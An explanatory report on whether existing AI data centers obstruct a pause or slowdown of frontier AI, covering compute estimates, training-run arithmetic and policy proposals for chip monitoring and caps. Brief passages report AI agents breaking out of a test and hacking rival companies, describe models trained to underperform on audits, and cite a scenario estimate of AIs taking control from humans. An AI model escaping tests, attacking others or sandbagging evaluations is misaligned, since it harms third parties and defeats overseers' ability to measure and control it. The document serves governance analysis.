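# Existing data centers as an obstacle to pausing or slowing frontier AI

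## Why do existing data centers matter to an AI pause?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers make and run these models in data centers full of specialized chips. Companies have been building these data centers rapidly since 2023, partly with borrowed money. A pause is a temporary halt to making frontier models more capable, whether voluntary or required by a law or treaty. A slowdown is slower progress without a halt. Anyone who proposes either one has to say what should happen to the chips already running. Critics commonly object that there is now so much hardware, with so much money tied up in it, that no good answer exists. Others consider data centers the one part of AI development that a government could easily find and inspect.

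### What the buildings contain

Compute is the computing capacity, mainly specialized chips, that developers use to train and run models. Most of these chips are GPUs, processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, describes the industry's standard cabinet in *What you need to know about AI data centers*. It is a little over two meters tall, holds 72 Nvidia GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a cabinet in a data center that does no AI work. Air cannot remove that much heat, so liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, and large chillers outside the building release it. A site also has switches that let thousands of chips work together, a grid connection or an on-site gas plant (often both), and diesel generators for outages. Epoch AI estimates that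 the chips themselves use less than half of a site's power.

When complete, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will need about as much electricity as Seattle and have more than 250 times the computing power of the machine that trained GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. Construction and equipment cost about $32 billion over roughly two years. Nearly all of that money is spent before the site earns anything, so the timing of a pause matters a great deal to whoever paid.

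A training run is the computation that produces or improves a model. Its size is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that the chips perform. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. A 2024 iPad Pro would need around 400,000 years to do the same computation. Inference means running a finished model to answer users or do work. A single answer takes far less computation, roughly 10^14 FLOP, so by these figures one frontier training run uses as much arithmetic as five trillion answers.

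The same chips can train AI models and run them (inference), but training takes far more of them. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. A rule about training therefore concerns a small number of very large sites, while a rule about inference would have to cover small sites too.

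### Who owns the chips, and what they do all day

Most of the hardware belongs to hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use and mostly rent from hyperscalers and neoclouds. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are smaller companies that rent out AI chips and often borrow heavily to buy them. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab use chips that their parent companies own.

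The company that a pause would bind is often not the company that bought the chips. In 2026, for example, xAI agreed to rent its competitor Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data center xAI had been using for its own models, and part of a second site, for up to $15 billion a year. If a pause leaves rented chips unused, the loss may fall on a landlord or lender that has never trained a model.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five frontier developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The worldwide total was perhaps 16 million H100 equivalents (a unit that counts chips by their performance relative to one Nvidia H100). Much of the rest is probably used to recommend posts and advertisements, serve smaller developers and open models, or run systems for video, biology and robotics.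 Epoch AI says the estimate is tentative because Google and Meta do not disclose how they divide their chips.

The split within a single developer is better known, at least for OpenAI. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for inference and half for research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about $500 million, or roughly 10%, paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to smaller trial runs, generating artificial training data, and basic research. The share spent on final runs was 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers.

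These figures are shares of spending at only three companies. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending. Even so, a rule that stops only the biggest runs leaves most of a developer's research compute available for other work.

### Four things called a pause

The word covers at least four policies, and they do quite different things to the chips.

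A cap on training runs prohibits any run above a set number of FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a draft treaty that sets the cap at 10^24 FLOP, about a five-hundredth of Grok 4's run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" with a similar aim, preventing dangerous training runs by restricting access to compute. A cap alone would still allow inference and experiments below the limit, and algorithmic progress (better methods that give the same capability for less compute) would keep making the permitted runs more powerful. Barnett cites estimates that these methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. That range is too wide to plan with, but even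 at the low end, a run at the cap two years from now would achieve what takes nine times as much compute today.

A halt to capability research is meant to close that gap. The developer stops looking for ways to make frontier models better at any scale. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a company under such an agreement as still able to serve its existing models to customers. Scher and colleagues combine the research halt with the cap. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a rule that would have nearly the same effect by restricting chips instead of research. A developer would have to spend all of its compute on inference for outside customers and leave idle any chips it could not use that way. People could still think up more efficient methods, but they would have no chips to train models on.

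A company can also pause on its own. The Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* reports that OpenAI paused the training of new models in the summer of 2026, after a swarm of its AI agents broke out of a test and hacked rival companies, and that OpenAI has since resumed training. A voluntary pause needs no law or inspectors, but it lasts only as long as the company wants, and competitors can keep working throughout.

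In June 2026 Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version of a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders leads in the Senate. It would ban new data centers, and the expansion of existing ones, until Congress has passed safeguards on safety, jobs, electricity prices and the environment (Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Bernie Sanders, presents slowing AI development as a purpose of the bill, to give democracy time to catch up. More than 1,000 American communities tried to introduce temporary bans or other limits on data centers in 2026, according to Financial Times research reported in the Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays*.

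A construction ban limits future data centers, while the cap, the research halt and the company hold restrict how developers use existing ones. People often confuse these two kinds of measure. Under a construction ban alone, developers could use every chip now running to train new models, and frontier developers could still grow by renting chips now used for other purposes. Epoch AI makes a related point that if compute growth slowed for ordinary economic reasons, companies could still research and train new models with a fixed amount of compute. A cap on training doesn't stop chip deliveries, so a developer would end the pause with more chips than it started with, unless another rule or a loss of investor confidence prevented it.

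### One company, 100 units

Suppose a developer rents 100 units of compute. It uses 50 to serve customers, 5 for final training runs, and 45 for experiments and other research. These are roughly OpenAI's proportions, based on its even split between serving customers and developing models in 2025 and its final-run share in 2024. The government then orders the developer to stop all capability research for one year but lets it keep serving its existing models.

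The company could use the 50 units it had used for research to serve more customers, if there is enough demand at a worthwhile price. It could also use them for safety research, some of which needs a lot of compute, try to sublet them, or leave them idle.

During a pause, the developer still owes rent on all 100 units, though only the 50 that serve customers bring in revenue. Investors had been covering the difference partly because they were promised a better model next year. If the developer stops paying rent, the cloud company loses that income, and if it borrowed to buy the chips, its lenders may not be repaid.

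On the day the order lapses, the company has 50 units free for research. If it used all of them to train its next model in a single run, that run would have ten times the compute of its earlier final runs. The multiple might be larger if new hardware kept arriving during the year. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and a company growing at that pace would finish the year with 400 units. But the effective gain might also be much smaller, because the company would have gone a year without the experiments it uses to learn how to make good use of a run that size.

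The obstacle that data centers pose to a pause is really three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

One reason is that a pause costs more when the hardware is already there and someone is waiting to be paid for it. Barnett, who favors preserving the option of restraint, concedes that large investments such as the current buildout are based on the assumption that capabilities will keep improving.

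Existing data centers also matter because of what could happen after a pause ends. Compute overhang is compute that developers could quickly put into larger training runs or more research once a restriction ends. The worry is that it would build up during a pause and then cause a sudden jump in progress. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that people often overstate this risk. In its analysis, rapid progress follows only if two conditions hold: the restriction ends suddenly or developers evade it, and developers can then largely catch up to where they would have been. If progress instead resumes at its old rate, a one-year pause delays everything by about a year.

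The remaining claim is that existing data centers create political opposition to a pause. Companies that need to keep their chips in use have a reason to fight one, and governments and users who have come to depend on the services may too. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint much as they already lobby against regulation.

Any one of these can hold without the others. Letting inference continue makes a pause cheaper, but it also keeps every chip powered, maintained and ready for training on the day the rule lapses. Switching the chips off would cost far more, and the overhang would remain as long as the chips stayed in the building. The alarm a slowdown causes can also differ from its actual cost. When the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, Nvidia's shares fell 3% in a day and those of SoftBank, a large OpenAI shareholder, fell 11%. But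 an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis told the Los Angeles Times that he expected no material slowdown in growth, since customers would go on using current models.

### The case that large sites help

The opposing claim, based on the same facts, is that a developer that needs a gigawatt of power and rows of giant chillers cannot easily hide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a public database compiled from satellite images, permits and other open sources. In late 2025 it covered 13 large American sites, which together held about 15% of all the AI compute that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. A government with inspectors could presumably track much more. Barnett says that, weighted by performance, the vast majority of AI chips sit in relatively few large data centers, which would make tracking much easier. *On restraining AI development for the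 sake of safety*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay that is fairly pessimistic about restraint in general, still counts frontier AI's reliance on large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain as a significant source of leverage.

Knowing where a data center is does not reveal what its chips are doing, though. Epoch AI acknowledges that outsiders often do not know for sure who is using the compute in a data center once it is running. This hardly matters for a construction ban, because new buildings are visible in satellite images. But a training cap or a research halt permits some uses of a chip and forbids others, and satellite images do not show which is taking place.

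## How much AI compute is installed, and how large a training run could it support?

The installed compute base, meaning all the AI chips in working data centers, came to roughly 16 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 and has grown quickly since. The largest sites hold perhaps 700,000 H100 equivalents or more. A training run that used an entire site of that size for 100 days could use about four times as much compute as Grok 4, the largest run with a public estimate. All of these numbers are uncertain because chip companies don't consistently disclose what they sell.

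### How researchers count the chips

Most published estimates of installed AI compute start from chip sales. Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's reported revenue from AI computing products, which was $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025. It divides the revenue among the chip models on sale in each quarter, then uses their prices to estimate how many of each Nvidia sold. For the first quarter of 2024, it estimates sales of about 550,000 H100s and closely related H200s at roughly $25,000 each, with a 90% range of 467,000 to 647,000 chips.

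Different chips can be added together by converting them to H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does this by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. (An 8-bit operation uses numbers stored as eight binary digits. Using fewer digits makes the arithmetic faster but less precise.) One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s, and one of Nvidia's older A100s as about a third of one. The measure excludes memory and the speed of the links between chips, which matter a great deal for some work. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running AI agents, on an index that includes both, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

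Most of the sales estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Epoch AI is most confident in its figures for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon's Trainium chips, for which the evidence is indirect. The estimates cover five chip designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), which account for the large majority of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI counts chips when they are delivered, which may be months before they have a building and a power connection.

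The number of chips can also be estimated from power use. OpenAI has disclosed that its computing fleet drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into chip counts in its *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Because OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia hardware on long contracts, Epoch assumes that each year's additions match the mix of chips Nvidia was selling, after a delay for installation. It estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

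Researchers estimate a single site's power from satellite images, permits and company statements. Sometimes they infer a building's power from the cooling equipment visible outside it. When they know the number and type of chips, they multiply the number by the server power per chip, which is more reliable but seldom possible. About 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. According to *AI data centers*, Epoch AI's database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026. Sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find and together use a significant amount of power.

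The methods roughly agree. OpenAI's figures imply about 1.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, so 16 million of them would need about 17 gigawatts, and Epoch AI puts the worldwide power draw of AI compute in mid-2026 at tens of gigawatts. This is a weak check because the same organization made both estimates, but a tenfold error would probably have shown up.

### The world total and its growth

Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that 16 million of these were in operation by then, assuming that chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation. If they take longer, fewer were in operation.

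The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. According to Epoch AI, it grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy the H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

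When sales grow at a constant rate for long enough, the total sold grows at about the same rate. The industry had sold 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, so growth of 2.5x per year implies a total of about 50 million by the end of 2026. Shipments during 2026 make this extrapolation plausible. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100 equivalents in the third quarter alone, a tenth of the industry's total through 2025.

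Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, converted OpenAI's own spending forecasts into compute. They found that the company's compute would grow at close to the historical rate until about 2028, then more slowly.

The five hyperscalers own 71% of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold, or about 14 million, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* names Google as the largest owner. The leading developers use much less. Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 put OpenAI first, followed by Google DeepMind with 1.58 million, Anthropic with 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab with 1 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX) with 0.6 million. DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

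Customs records and estimates of domestic production suggest that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch AI, quoted in the chip-industry newsletter *Weekly*, estimates that Chinese companies had 1.16 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, or about 6% of the total sold, excluding smuggled chips and compute outside China. Epoch AI notes that American export controls generally allow Chinese firms to rent foreign cloud compute, so the chips inside China are only part of what they can use. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese clusters as lower bounds because so little is public.

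### The largest sites

A training run needs many chips in one place, or at least closely connected, so the size of the largest sites matters as much as the world total. According to Epoch AI's summary of *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025), the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months and their purchase cost doubled every 13 months. Performance grew about 2.5-fold a year while spending grew 1.9-fold, and the difference came from better performance per dollar.

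Growth has since sped up. The most compute at any single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when, according to Epoch AI, a Google site was the largest with 80,000 H100 equivalents. Colossus 1 reached 100,000 that September and 200,000 the following February. Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site became the largest in June 2025, with 300,000. Epoch AI now estimates that New Carlisle has roughly 700,000, with a capital cost of $35 billion. The highest power capacity at any single data center has doubled more slowly, every ten months, because each generation of chips does more arithmetic per watt.

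Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives these figures for November 2026:

| Site | Power available to computing hardware |
|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 946 MW |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 MW |

Microsoft plans a data center in Wisconsin that would reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

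Ranking the sites by computing power may give a different order. In a November 2026 report on a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI calls Colossus 2 the world's largest AI data center and says the Huawei site has only 7% of its capacity. If Colossus 2 had as much computing power per megawatt as OpenAI's fleet did at the end of 2025, it would hold about 870,000 H100 equivalents. The real number is probably higher if its chips are newer than the average chip in OpenAI's fleet.

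### From chips to a training run

Four quantities determine the size of a run:

FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Take 500,000 H100 equivalents, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, and run them at 35% utilization for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds:

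500,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP

That is three times the estimate of 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4. With the same speed, utilization and duration, larger groups of chips give these results:

| Chips in the run | H100 equivalents | FLOP in 100 days | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 500,000 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 3 |
| New Carlisle | 700,000 | 2.1 × 10^27 | 4 |
| Half of OpenAI's fleet, end of 2025 | 870,000 | 2.6 × 10^27 | 5 |
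| All of OpenAI's fleet, end of 2025 | 1,743,000 | 5.3 × 10^27 | 11 |
| All working AI chips, end of 2025 | 16 million | 4.8 × 10^28 | about 100 |

The size of the run is proportional to each input, so a 200-day run would be twice as large as a 100-day run. With the other inputs held fixed, the 90% range for OpenAI's installed compute implies that a run on its whole fleet would use between 3.8 × 10^27 and 6.6 × 10^27 FLOP.

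The assumed chip speed of 10^15 operations per second is right for 16-bit training but may be too low. Epoch AI's method note, reposted as *Largest AI Data Center*, gives the H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about twice its 16-bit speed. According to Epoch AI, major developers now widely train with 8-bit numbers. If every step of a run used them and utilization stayed at 35%, all the results above would double. The 35% is also an assumption, and Whitfill and colleagues describe the utilization rates in their own conversions as partly guesswork.

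Grok 4 is also an old point of comparison. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and on that trend the largest run a year after Grok 4 would use 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. New Carlisle could complete that run in about four months. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, but companies may well have trained larger models without disclosing it.

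### Why the world's chips cannot join one run

The last row of the table is a theoretical maximum that no developer could approach, because rival companies own the chips and most of the chips are already in use. A cloud company can't simply take back hardware it has rented to OpenAI under a multi-year contract, and OpenAI can't stop serving its roughly one billion users without losing revenue that helps pay the rent.

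Even if one owner held all the chips, physical limits on combining distant sites would remain. In ordinary training, each chip works on part of the data or part of the model, and then the chips exchange results before any of them can continue. A model with a trillion adjustable numbers, each taking up two bytes, fills two terabytes, and a link carrying one terabit per second would need 16 seconds to send a full copy. A long run repeats such exchanges many thousands of times. Inside a data center, many short, fast connections share the traffic, but chips at distant sites could spend much of their time waiting for results. Developers can reduce the waiting by exchanging results less often, though this may make the training less effective.

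The estimate in the New Carlisle row may be optimistic for the same reason. Epoch AI counts buildings with the same owner or operator as one data center if they are within about 10 kilometers of each other, even if no network connects them. OpenAI's computing capacity is even more scattered because the company rents from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and others, so a single training run across all of it would be very hard to organize.

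Memory is another constraint, because the chips in a training run must together hold the model and a good deal of working data, and many of the world's AI chips are small or old. In 2024 Google took delivery of about 1.45 million TPU v5e chips, which together count as only 288,000 H100 equivalents. A developer using them alongside Nvidia's chips would need different software for each, and the faster chips would repeatedly sit idle while the slower ones finished unless the developer divided the work very carefully.

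Chips also fail. If each chip failed once every five years on average, a run on 500,000 chips would have about 270 failures a day, or one every five minutes, and a run on 16 million chips would have one every ten seconds. A single failure can halt every chip that is waiting for the missing result. Developers keep spare chips ready and save the state of the run at intervals, so that they lose only the work since the last save. They can manage failures this way at the scale of today's largest sites, but the time lost to failures grows with the number of chips and lowers utilization.

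### What developers use their chips for

Companies choose to make their final training runs much smaller than their fleets would allow. OpenAI's final runs probably use only around 5% of its fleet, since most of its research compute goes to experiments. Over 100 days, 5% of the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would yield 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, about half the compute used to train Grok 4. A developer could therefore do a far larger run without buying hardware, by diverting chips from experiments or customers for a few months.

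Newer figures are scarce. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its compute evenly between research and inference in 2025, based on press reports and company statements. Research's share was down from 2024, but the amount of compute OpenAI used for research still grew. An even split would have left about 870,000 H100 equivalents for research at the end of 2025, more than twice OpenAI's entire fleet of 386,000 a year earlier. The company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, but Epoch AI has not published a split for that year.

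Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025. They used the company's tax filings and Epoch AI's data to estimate its spending on training and experiments, excluding inference, and converted the dollars into FLOP. The estimated compute grew at a roughly constant exponential rate. The estimates combine experiments with final training runs, so we can't tell from them whether the balance between the two changed.

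### How long the chips last

AI chips generally last several years, but Epoch AI calls their exact lifetime controversial and does not subtract retired chips from its totals. Many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in use.

The omission makes little difference while sales grow this fast. If sales rise 2.5-fold every year, 60% of all the compute ever sold is less than a year old, 84% is less than two years old, and only about 6% is more than three years old. Even if every chip stopped working after three years, the total would be about 7% too high.

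Retirements would matter more if deliveries stopped. If chips last four years and no new ones arrive, then on the same growth assumption the working stock would be down about 4% after one year, 14% after two and 38% after three. Only a small part of the hardware would therefore be retired during a pause of a year or two, and companies might also install new chips in that time.

Owners also replace chips that still work. By Epoch AI's figures, an A100 draws up to 400 watts and an H100 up to 700, but the A100 does only about a third as much work, so it needs about 80% more electricity for the same arithmetic. A company that is short of power therefore gains by replacing its A100s with newer chips. A company with spare power can keep its A100s running, or use the ones that others have replaced.

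## What would a pause do with the chips that already exist?

Nearly all of today's AI chips would still work after a pause of a year or two, so a pause would need rules for what owners may do with them and whether they may add more. Published proposals range from switching most chips off to letting the world's compute grow perhaps a hundredfold while governments hold back the software.

### Switching the chips off

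The bluntest option is to leave the chips idle. Owners would keep the hardware but could not run it, except for any share the government exempted. The AI Futures Project treats this as an international fallback in case the United States and China agree to a pause without having prepared for one. Each country might then have to shut down the large majority of its GPUs for a time. Inspection would be fairly simple, since inspectors would only need to confirm that the machines were off.

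An order to idle chips doesn't stop deliveries of new ones. Without a second rule against deliveries, companies could keep filling data centers with chips they weren't allowed to turn on, though few would want to pay for them.

When drafting their treaty at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and colleagues considered decommissioning both the existing chips and the supply chain that makes them. A country that broke the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to react. They chose a more permissive design to keep the economic value of running today's models.

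### Selling all of it to customers

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project set out four options for the US government. The simplest would require developers to use all their compute for inference for external customers, which would also stop them from using their own models for research. The project considers this a stopgap until the government is ready to let training resume, and thinks the government could impose it today with little preparation. The rule doesn't limit chip deliveries, so the number of chips could keep growing.

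The word "external" matters because, if all inference counted, a developer could have its model write millions of practice problems with solutions and save them as training data. An outside company could also generate this data as a paying customer and sell it back to the developer. The project would therefore have developers agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data or records of customers' use. Auditors from the government or an independent organization would have the access of a privileged employee and check that the customers' work was genuine. If the penalties were harsh enough, interviews with whistleblowers might be sufficient.

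The project admits two main weaknesses. Companies might generate data early and store it for later training, and their staff would keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models. Neither would let a developer train a frontier model during the pause, but a developer with a large store of data could start a big training run sooner once the pause ended. The 100% rule also leaves developers no compute for their own safety research. The project would like to allow some, but says safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research.

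### Floors for customers and for safety research

A compute floor requires a company to devote a minimum share of its compute to a stated use. The project's second option sets two floors, for example 70% for external customers and 25% for safety research that the company publishes. That leaves at most 5% for training, experiments and everything else that improves the models.

The developer with 100 units of compute would go from using 50 for research and training to using 5. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, told Lawfare that his team guesses a tenfold cut in compute would make AI research about three times slower. The floors would slow research less than this, because some safety research also makes models more capable. The project assumes this spillover is worth another 5% of compute, which makes the cut fivefold. On the same guess, research would run at a little under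 half its old speed.

The publication requirement is meant to spare auditors from deciding what counts as safety research. A company that used its safety allocation to improve its models would pay for the compute and then share the results with every competitor. But companies won't want to use their best code in experiments if they must publish it, so they may learn less about their real models from the safety research. The project would exempt some material from publication, such as code that reveals a model's design. It would also start the safety floor at about 5% and raise it later.

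A percentage floor also weakens as the stock of chips grows. If a developer with 100 units grew as fast as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, it would have 1,600 units two years later. Five percent of that is 80 units, more than the 50 it used before the rule. If the developer instead grew 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of worldwide chip sales, the 5% share would pass 50 units in the third year.

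The government would have to keep adjusting the floors, and the project wants it to base the changes on what the models can do. Auditors would test both public and unreleased models, using a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index along with some private tests. A company might train its models to do badly on these tests, but the project thinks auditors could probably catch this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks and by reviewing the company's research for signs that it had trained models to underperform.

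### Limiting the models instead of the chips

The project's third option, an alternative to the floors, puts no limit on compute. A company could use an AI model for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. The company could still train new models, sell access to them and install as many chips as it liked. Auditors would look at what each model was doing and decide whether that work counted as AI research.

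The lag would slow progress only a little while humans still do most of the research. It would slow progress more as models took over the research, which is when a slowdown matters most to the project. The public would also probably get each new model before its developer could use it to build the next one.

The fourth option is a cap on risk. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period leads to an existential catastrophe, and the government would require the company to keep that estimate below a limit, such as 1% a month. The company could use its chips however it liked within the limit, so one that adopted a safer but less efficient design could keep training.

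The project calls that limit "enormously high". The figure comes from an illustration, since the project is highly uncertain about the real numbers. In the illustration, hypothetical assessors find that racing ahead would carry a 75% chance of AIs irreversibly taking control from humans, and that a risk cap could reduce this to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month, their combined risk would reach 40% in about 17 months. The project also concedes that the estimates are subjective, that companies would press the assessors to lower them, and that a government could use them to punish a company it disliked. Compute floors are cruder but harder to abuse in that way.

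All four are domestic rules, and the project estimates that Chinese developers would catch up in about a year if American developers halted. An international agreement could last for years or decades, and much more hardware could accumulate in that time.

### MIRI's agreement: keep the chips, watch them all

MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 is designed for a halt that could last decades. The United States and China would lead it, each with a veto. Anyone could do a training run below 10^22 FLOP without permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and could use only methods on an approved list. Runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, apart from exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. Further training of existing models would be capped at a lower level, 10^23 FLOP, because many of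 those models are already public and governments cannot recall them.

The rules for existing chips would apply to any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, each country would have to find all such groups and move them to declared sites that inspectors can visit. Each country would also give the agreement's technical body a list of the chips and their locations, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction. Smaller groups could stay where they are, as long as nobody linked them together.

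The limit of 16 makes illegal training on unmonitored chips very slow. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need about a week for 10^22 FLOP and two years for 10^24. But at the speed and utilization assumed earlier, the 700,000 H100 equivalents at the New Carlisle data center could complete the largest permitted run in a little over an hour. The draft therefore gives inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, at least until someone develops tamper-resistant on-chip monitoring.

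Owners could keep running existing models for customers inside the declared sites. The number of chips there could also grow under supervision, since the draft has inspectors track new production to stop smuggling. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that left the agreement would still have its data centers and might build something dangerous before others could stop it. They think strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough to address this danger.

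The draft also bans research into better training methods, because they would let fewer chips reach the same capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. To keep up, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Without the research ban, inspectors would soon have to monitor ordinary computers.

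### Plan A: more chips, slower software

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2026, the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI better than the best humans at everything) from 2030 to 2040. As in MIRI's draft, the two countries locate existing chips and move them to sites that both can inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, reports the project's estimate that the countries could find 98.5% of the chips. At the end of 2025, the missing 1.5% would have been about 240,000 H100 equivalents, more than Colossus 1 held in February 2025. The project calculates that a secret program using the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

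MIRI's plan would then stop frontier training and the research behind it, while Plan A would let both continue under a limit on how capable the models may be. The two governments would raise that limit together, then hold it in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts.

Computing capacity would keep growing under the plan Kokotajlo described to Lawfare, which divides data centers into two kinds. Inference sites would serve customers privately, and slow connections between their chips would make them very inefficient for training. At training sites, developers would publish all their research and training so that regulators and outside scientists could see how they make each model. If a new method looks dangerous, governments could negotiate a ban on it. Buteau, in *ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, adds that governments would limit how fast computing capacity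 grows by auctioning permits, and would pay the proceeds to citizens.

The growth could still be enormous. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique, reports that the plan limits inference according to how much privacy users get. Inference with no guarantee that the provider deletes users' data has the highest limit, 100 billion H100 equivalents, which is about 6,000 times all the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025.

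Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought has objected that so much hardware would be dangerous if the deal broke down. Kokotajlo said that the world might have ten or even a hundred times as much compute after a couple of years, and guessed that a hundredfold increase would make AI research ten times faster. Plan A would address the danger by letting each side disable the other's new data centers. Builders would install kill switches that both governments could use. If the governments didn't trust the switches, the United States could build its data centers in Mongolia and China could build its data centers in Canada, where the rival could easily seize them. If the rival tried, the owners would presumably destroy the chips first.

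Only data centers built under the deal would be at risk. Each country would keep the ones it had at the start, so even if the mechanism worked perfectly, the race would resume with the original hardware.

The critique objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before one side uses the switch. In one part of the scenario, the American and Chinese presidents bargain and threaten each other over a single training method. A nuclear launch shows up on radar, but there is no equally clear sign that a rival has begun a dangerous AI project. A government might also use the switch for unrelated reasons. One of the scenario's authors replied that he would welcome a better procedure and that the plan would improve on the present situation even without one. He didn't explain why a government should give a rival power over its economy before anyone has written the rules.

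### Limiting the stock itself

A government could also cap total compute without restricting its use. Developers could train whatever they liked on the chips they had but could not add to the total. Officials would check deliveries and construction. They would need to count H100 equivalents rather than megawatts, because replacing old chips with newer ones would provide more computation for the same power.

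ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* argues that a ban on new American data centers would not stop companies that want superintelligence, because they could put the same money and talent into better algorithms. This is a good objection to a construction ban alone, but a weaker one if the government also restricts training.

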